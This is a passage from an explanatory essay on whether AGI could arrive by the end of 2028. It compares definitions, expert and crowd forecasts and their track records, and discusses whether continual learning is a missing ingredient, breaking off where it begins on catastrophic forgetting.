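# Whether AGI is achievable within two years, and which algorithms may still be missing

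## What counts as AGI, and what counts as a new algorithm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across essentially all cognitive work, from writing software to planning a clinical trial or learning an unfamiliar office job. It is general, unlike programs that beat every human at one thing, such as chess. People who build and study AI disagree about whether such a system will exist by the end of 2028, roughly two years from December 2026. They disagree partly about computing power, data and algorithms, and partly because they use "AGI" for several thresholds, which AI systems could cross years apart.

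### Where to draw the line

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualifies as AGI. "I think we're there," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company's 2018 charter instead defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as quoted in an overview of definitions by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term now serves marketing. Australian specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).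 Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, so there is no agreed result that could prove him wrong.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines "weakly general AI" by four tests that a single system must pass. It has to reach the silver standard of the Loebner Prize, an old Turing-test contest, and resolve ambiguous pronouns in a standard set of sentences. It also has to score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. Models exceeded the SAT threshold long ago, but the forecasting question was still open in July 2026, perhaps because someone has to run all four tests on one system and announce the result.

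Metaculus also has a stricter question, which includes general robotic abilities. In July 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the strict one, so the end of 2028 falls between them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls the strict version too demanding because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lax because it omits long projects and new scientific ideas. A model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

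Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the rarest. The system would have to come up with an important conjecture, a new theory of physics, or a new genre of art; proving an existing conjecture would not be enough. He also included physical intelligence, the control of a body. In October, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) described a concrete version, the "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

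Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done each of these things, but no one person has done all of them. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that definitions this demanding describe an intelligence that no single person has, and that only a large group of top experts would have between them. A system could therefore match capable professionals at nearly all their work and still fail Hassabis's test.

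Researchers who forecast AI for a living have mostly moved to narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "AGI" only as a loose label for a bundle of them. Two matter most for the window to 2028:

- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** can fully automate AI research and development. In plain terms, a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The working test covers coding and also "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A SAR has to match the taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, while using 1% of the company's computing power.
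- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive task. Its test is economic. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time.

SAR probably comes before TED-AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* argues that TED-AI might need substantially more capability, because it requires AI to fix every remaining weakness relative to humans, such as poor vision, even those that hardly matter for AI research. It also points out that some engineers deep in the chip supply chain rely on years of detailed experience that no AI has by default. The date of TED-AI depends heavily on whether "cognitive ability" includes that experience or only the capacity to acquire it.

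TED-AI is the closest of these milestones to AGI in the sense of matching humans across essentially all cognitive work, though its standard is top experts rather than capable people. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) treats "AGI" and TED-AI as the same thing in its charts. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a forecast of what will exist in 2028 has to allow for such delays.

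### How developers build and run a current model

A frontier language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, engineers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the network learns in training.

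A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user wants. Developers correct for this partly by having people compare answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass certain tests. The model writes out many attempts, each with its reasoning. A checking program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more probable. The developer needs a way to recognise a correct result but doesn't have to supply the reasoning. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, says this method works best where nobody can dispute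 what counts as success, and gives this as one reason for the speed of progress in mathematics and coding. Much office work has no such clear measure of success, because feedback comes late and two managers may give opposite verdicts on the same report.

Training then stops and people start using the model. A user can still get better answers by using more computation on each one, since the model can reason at greater length before it replies, or make many attempts from which software picks the most common result. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to another program. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and this loop can continue for hours.

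None of this changes the model's weights, which normally stay fixed and identical for every user until the company trains a new version. Whatever the model takes in during a job has to fit into its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user supplies, the results of commands and the model's own reasoning. Several commercial models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A model can use the text in its window to pick up a new notation or follow the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase, an ability researchers call in-context learning. When the session ends, the model loses that text unless the surrounding software has saved notes to a file, and reading those notes in a later session doesn't change the weights.

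Kantrowitz described this to Hassabis as a goldfish brain. Hassabis agreed that the ideal would be a technique that changes the model itself over time, and said nobody had found one yet. He cited DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch, as a system that learned well from its own experience, but in a far simpler setting than the real world.

### Scaling, data and algorithms

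Hastings-Woodhouse lists three inputs to a model: computing power, data and algorithms. When asking which algorithms may be missing, we have to separate two kinds, because a way to do the same training with less computing power is a very different discovery from a new way of learning.

More computing power means a larger network, more training steps or more attempts per problem, with broadly the same code. More or better data can be new text, a set of expert-written problems, or a simulated office in which an agent practises and a program marks its work. Improvements to existing algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer calculations, or handle a longer context with the same number. Forecasters often multiply these gains by the raw computing power and call the product "effective compute". A new learning principle would change how the system acquires knowledge. A clear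 example would be a network that kept learning on the job, altering its weights after a few experiences without losing any of its older skills.

In practice the categories overlap. Reinforcement learning uses computing power to produce data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that what he calls "scaling up" also involves innovation. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful, although its own model still depends on something close to that.

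Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. In 2024 OpenAI took an existing model, GPT-4o, and used reinforcement learning to produce o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that few non-specialists can answer, but o1 did about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field. To a user, o1 looked like a new kind of system.

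Much of the method was familiar. Reinforcement learning is decades old, the network was a standard type, and the weights still stayed fixed after training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025 and showed that even a very simple form of the method worked. Earlier attempts had struggled because weaker models made so many errors that they seldom reached a correct answer to reward, so the old idea became usable partly because of scale.

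o1 therefore does not count as a new algorithm if that requires a new learning principle. It improved existing algorithms by combining known parts and then using large amounts of computing power. But a critic who said in 2023 that predicting text was not enough for reliable reasoning also had a point, because the models lacked a training stage that developers could later add. Anyone who now names a missing ingredient should say whether it would be an addition of that size or a replacement for the whole method.

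### Whether an ingredient is missing

One view is that present methods are enough to reach AGI, given more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed roughly this view; Hastings-Woodhouse quotes him as saying that the company knows how to build AGI. Supporters point to past progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project writes that the past ten years have mostly been one supposed limitation after another being overcome. That progress is real, but it doesn't show that the remaining limitations will be overcome too. Kokotajlo himself finds it plausible that these include learning after training and learning from little data.

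Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates are continual learning, better memory, a context window that keeps only what is important, and better long-term planning. He is sure that large models trained the way today's are will be a key component of AGI, but he doesn't know whether they will be the only one. If the missing piece can be added to existing models, as reinforcement learning was, developers can use it almost immediately with the data centres and training software they already have.

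Others think AGI needs a different paradigm. Hassabis says Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end, a view Hassabis rejects. If LeCun is right, further scaling will produce better tools but not AGI, and a replacement would have to start small and take years to grow.

None of these positions determines when AGI will arrive, and someone who is more confident that an essential ingredient is missing can still expect AGI sooner. Let *m* be the probability that an essential ingredient is missing, *a* the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if nothing is missing, and *b* the chance if something is. The overall probability is (1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*. Suppose one person is 80% sure that something is missing but thinks researchers will probably find it soon, and so sets *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.5. Their overall probability is 54%.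 Another person puts *m* at only 20% but expects shortages of chips and data to slow everything down, and so sets *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.05. Their overall probability is 17%.

Hassabis is a real example, since his October range of two to three years reaches into 2028. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* objects that he expects every problem on his list of what AGI still needs to be solved within a few years, even though the problems are old and he does not seem certain that the list is complete. The objection is strong if human researchers must make each discovery at the usual pace.

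Kokotajlo replies to such worries that AI may be able to automate its own research before anyone solves continual learning. Large file systems and frequent retraining might substitute for continual learning, and pooling lessons from all the deployed copies of a model might make up for each copy learning slowly. The automated researchers would then find what is missing. He says only that this is plausible. On this view, SAR is the milestone to watch because it could arrive before AGI and then speed up the remaining progress towards it.

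## Forecasts and surveys, and how accurate they have been

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because its arrival would be a one-time event. Forecasters have track records on related questions, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and when an AI would first solve a famous mathematical problem. Those records matter because current estimates for AGI, or for something beyond it, range from 2027 to mid-century.

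### Current forecasts

Metaculus combines the estimates of anyone who chooses to answer, about 1,900 people for its strict AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a recruited panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting political events.

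Other estimates come from individuals. Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the odds of Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and gives his own in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
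|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | Second half of 2026 | One system passes four set tests | 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 |
| Metaculus, strict question | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotic abilities | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
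| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Hassabis, reported by Kanchwala | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years away; no probability given |
| Christiano, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
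| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Most of these figures don't directly give a probability of AGI by the end of 2028. For the strict Metaculus question, linear interpolation between the 25% and 50% dates gives about 32%. The same method gives about 65% for the weak question.

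The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that, at some time before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming it happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and, for the second, gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the probability of AGI by 2039 at 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the probability by 2028 must be lower. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

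Christiano's estimate has a different condition. It assumes that companies continue at full speed, which he is publicly urging them not to do. Someone who accepts his figure but sees an even chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year would put the overall probability at one in six. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system much better than humans at almost everything. That is well beyond AGI, so his probability of AGI in the same year must be at least as high.

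### How the dates have moved

Metaculus forecasters have changed their minds twice in two years. Barnett (2020) posed the strict question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the median answer was then about 50 years away. In early 2025 the median was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved to October 2033, and in June 2026 it was still in 2033, though in February. It then moved more than two years earlier within a few months.

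Well-known individual forecasters followed a similar path. FutureSearch, which tracks a group of them, found that most moved their dates later during 2025, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone in the group who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. A median that moves more than three years later and then most of the way back, all in under two years, is a poor guide to a two-year window, even though forecasters should update on new evidence.

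Some published forecasts are out of date. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. He made that revision in January and has since replaced it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The August update shortened his timelines slightly further, and the November update shortened them much more. In late November he told Patel that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027.

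Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. He put AGI three to five years away earlier in 2026 and two to three years away in October, though Kanchwala points out that other outlets give different earlier figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain. It is unclear whether he still thinks, as he did in January, that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, because the October remarks Kanchwala reports are about the date, the Einstein Test and what AGI could do for science. The shorter forecast doesn't imply that he now thinks scaling is enough. He may think that researchers have found some of what was missing, or he may expect them to find it sooner.

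### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds on the same event in the same conversation, so definitions explain little of the difference between their forecasts. They disagree about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs would get more research progress out of those resources, which would produce still better AIs, repeating the cycle. This loop might deliver ten years of progress in six months if it continues for long enough, but it would stop early if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

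Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in that loop. He told Patel that it had a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. That period runs to late 2029, so his figure for the end of 2028 may be a little below the 20% in Patel's summary. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He can accept most of what critics say about today's systems without changing his date, because he expects automated researchers to remove weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data.

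Both also made predictions for 2027, which anyone will be able to check in a year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control a robot in simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

The result at the end of 2028 will be limited evidence about whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. If Kokotajlo's probability of AI beyond any human expert by then is taken as 55% and Erdil's as 20%, an observer who trusts the two equally should raise their confidence in Kokotajlo from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.20), or 73%, if it arrives in time. If it does not, their confidence in Erdil should rise from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.45), or 64%.

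### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of a wider group of AI researchers give later dates. In 2023, researchers who had published at leading venues gave a median 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median in the previous year's survey was 2060, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey.

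The respondents' forecasts of nearer events were also often too late. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In 2023 the median researcher gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers that covered methods rather than dates. According to Voss, 76% of them considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. A respondent could choose "very unlikely" and, like Hassabis, still expect AGI soon, although people often cite the result as a forecast that AGI is far off.

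The 76% figure is the share of respondents who leaned, slightly or heavily, toward the view that an ingredient is missing, not the probability that one is. The phrase "current approaches" is also dated. In early 2025 reasoning models were only months old, and a respondent might have had in mind larger networks trained on more text, or might have included any amount of reinforcement learning. Those readings lead to different answers, and companies have since scaled up both. The survey is good evidence that most researchers in the field did not share Altman's confidence at the time, but much weaker evidence about methods as they stand at the end of 2026.

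### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

The most direct recent check on forecasters is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In October 2026 he compared what had happened with numerical forecasts by the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, as well as his own and those in *AI 2027*. For three of his own five panel forecasts, the result fell inside the range he had given, while the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred.

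Both of those misses were on benchmarks. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than those of most of the panel.

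The panel also underestimated METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the horizon would be at 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Todd had expected about six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October.

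Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year that month.

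Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the standing of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a problem of Millennium Prize standing by 2040. If the September result stands, the panel correctly favored this outcome, which came well before 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard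 problems with known answers and questions that need new insight.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4%, then 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who takes the first step to mean a steady gain of two points will expect 6% next and be badly wrong within a few steps.

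He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader expects in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

Some other counts are less favorable to the leaders. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which had reached their deadlines by September. Only one of those five came true, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Five is a tiny sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the most publicized claims. It also counts a prediction as a failure if it comes true late,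 whereas Todd's rule allows a delay of up to a year.

Kokotajlo's own scenario shows a similar delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%. They had overestimated the pace, but most forecasters had underestimated it by more.

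One group of forecasters predicted the pace of AI progress in 2025 fairly well, and their larger errors were underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined their predictions of where several benchmarks would stand at the end of that year. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, they were 20 points too low. Forecasters who expected AGI early and those who expected it late were about equally accurate.

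### From benchmarks to AGI

That last finding is a problem for choosing AGI forecasters by how well they predict benchmark results. If the same understanding led to both accurate one-year forecasts and a good AGI date, either the early or the late group should have done better. The two groups may have agreed about the next year's progress but disagreed about how much further there was to go.

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score by extending a curve, but to predict AGI they must also decide which point on the curve corresponds to AGI, or whether any does. The AI Futures Project has run into this problem with METR's time-horizon measure. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and that perhaps no finite one would. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the time horizon for every month of 2028 and still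 disagree about whether AGI will exist by then.

Todd's misses also count for less because they share a cause. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the time horizon, all rose quickly because the same models got better at reasoning and coding, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would miss all three. Programs can check answers in these areas, which suits reinforcement learning. Forecasts about less checkable work have held up better so far. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

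An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found a similar pattern in forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. If that pattern holds, it is reasonable to correct benchmark forecasts upwards, but it would be a mistake to do the same for forecasts of AI's spread through the economy. The rapid growth in revenue is a strong exception, but customers will pay for tools that fall well short of AGI.

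Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had found. A forecaster who was right about every benchmark in Todd's list could still be off by that much on real projects.

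Metaculus provides the closest thing to a direct test, because some of its predicted dates for AGI have passed. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI. In late 2024, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. It is now September 2027. The crowd's forecasts have so far been too early for AGI, though they were too late for many benchmarks.

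This is limited evidence, because even a perfect forecaster's median date should pass without the event half the time. The delay may also reflect the weak question's four set tests, which few people have a reason to run, more than the state of AI. Still, a record of underestimating progress on benchmarks does not by itself justify moving every AGI date earlier.

Todd's scoring does support the narrower conclusion that weakness at mathematics or programming is no longer a reason to expect AGI to be far off. The forecasts of the researchers who expected a major mathematical result in the 2050s are no longer a good reason either. Forecasters may still have other grounds for a late date, such as AI's limits in learning on the job, long projects without clear feedback, and physical skills, which his figures hardly address.

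### Why the forecasts differ

Changing the definition can move a forecast by years or decades. The Metaculus crowd puts its strict milestone three years after its weak one. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the gap was 69 years. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but didn't give the same odds of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so this gap is hard to defend. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs that people would want to keep for humans, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this kind of framing effect as a general weakness of expert surveys, and also warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part.

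Differences in definition cannot explain the gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, most of which probably comes from who answered. The Metaculus question includes robotics and the institute's excludes physical work, which on its own should make the institute's date earlier, yet it is 20 years later. The institute's cost limit and its requirement of 90th-percentile performance in every occupation should make its date later, but it would be surprising if they added two decades. Timing explains a little of the gap, since the panel answered before the Metaculus median moved earlier over the summer. Even in June, though, that median was 2033.

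Two older forecasts by groups of superforecasters illustrate this using the same definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus criteria. In 2023 Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent forecasting record, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same criteria. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, which must explain part of the difference. But Samotsvety's members had also engaged far more deeply with AI. That can make forecasters better informed, but it can also mean that the people who joined already thought AI was important. The figures alone are not enough to separate these effects.

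Company leaders have the clearest incentive to predict that AGI is near, because they need investors and recruits to believe it. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else, so Todd's rule of adding some delay to their forecasts is better than ignoring them. Incentives don't explain the rest of the pattern very well. Erdil works at Google DeepMind but gives a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo gives earlier dates even though he left OpenAI and wants AI companies to slow down. Campaigning for a slowdown is also a reason to stress early dates, but it is at least as plausible that Kokotajlo campaigns because he believes them.

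The many early forecasts of November 2026 are also not independent of one another. Mowshowitz describes a round of revisions after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic, and complains that much of it was people catching up with evidence they should already have used. Forecasts revised in response to the same report provide much less evidence than forecasts that reach the same view separately.

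Better definitions and a fairer choice of respondents would still leave a wide range of forecasts. The total variance in a set of probability forecasts has two parts: the average variance within each person's forecast and the variance between people's central estimates. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, each part made up roughly half of the total for experts. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the experts all agreed on a central estimate, about half of the variance would remain, from the uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

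## The argument that AI must keep learning after training

A language model stops learning when its training ends, and some critics think this alone will keep it from doing most jobs. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most jobs depend on knowledge that people gain by doing them.
2. A model with fixed weights cannot accumulate that knowledge.
3. Present models therefore cannot replace most workers, however capable they are on the first day.

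An AGI would have to be able to learn an unfamiliar job, and few people dispute that workers learn by working. The disagreement is about whether a model can store what it learns outside its weights, and about how long the weights will stay fixed.

### Patel's experience with AI assistants

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, made the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his show. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick clips to post online and write essays with him, passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model well.

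His human editors became extremely good because they noticed what his audience liked and adjusted their work. A model could start to make good suggestions once he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended.

Patel compares how users teach a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played. No pupil would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. Patel thinks users have no other way to teach a model.

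He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on the various kinds of office task to automate them within five years. The two disagree about how much of a job a company can teach a model in advance.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were buying simulated environments in which models could practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a company might reasonably pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expects a better method in two years. His argument is stronger for knowledge that exists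 in only one workplace, such as what a particular manager likes, because nobody can build a practice environment for that in advance.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the inability to learn on the job was seldom the main obstacle. He thought the models of 2025 failed at most useful tasks because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. In software, they could not yet match what a person does in three hours. He also thought that simple extra training would probably fix the problem with Patel's transcripts, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. Models have since become much better at long software tasks, so if Greenblatt was right in 2025, the inability to learn on the job is probably a larger part of what holds them back now.

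### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed have a more general reason to think that no amount of training in advance will be enough. Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, helped found modern reinforcement learning, and Javed is his former student. They founded the company Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents that learn from their own experience. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need "fundamentally new ideas".

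Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed explained their "big world hypothesis" in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems cannot each hold a complete model of the other, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world will work badly in another, so an agent must keep adjusting as its surroundings change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) restated the idea formally.

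Sutton and Javed conclude that developers cannot get around the problem with synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would first have to work out what data the drone needed, so its abilities would depend on the experts' abilities. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have compared the simulator with real driving and corrected it several times. He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators.

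The hypothesis is a good reason for any agent to keep adapting, but it does not show that the adaptation has to happen in the weights. Huang suggested that a model could keep the skills everyone needs in its weights and what it knows about one user in its context. Javed agrees that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but thinks that some changes are too fundamental for it. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, because they relied on that sense to walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but a written reminder to watch them would not be enough. Office workers rarely have to relearn anything so basic, so the example is probably more relevant to robots than to most remote jobs.

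Sutton considers large language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but he puts the fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He thinks most of the work remains, including continual learning and the ability to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Nobody knows how to measure fractions of intelligence, so his figure doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

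### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The obvious remedy is to keep training a model while people use it, though this can damage what it learned earlier, as a small example shows.

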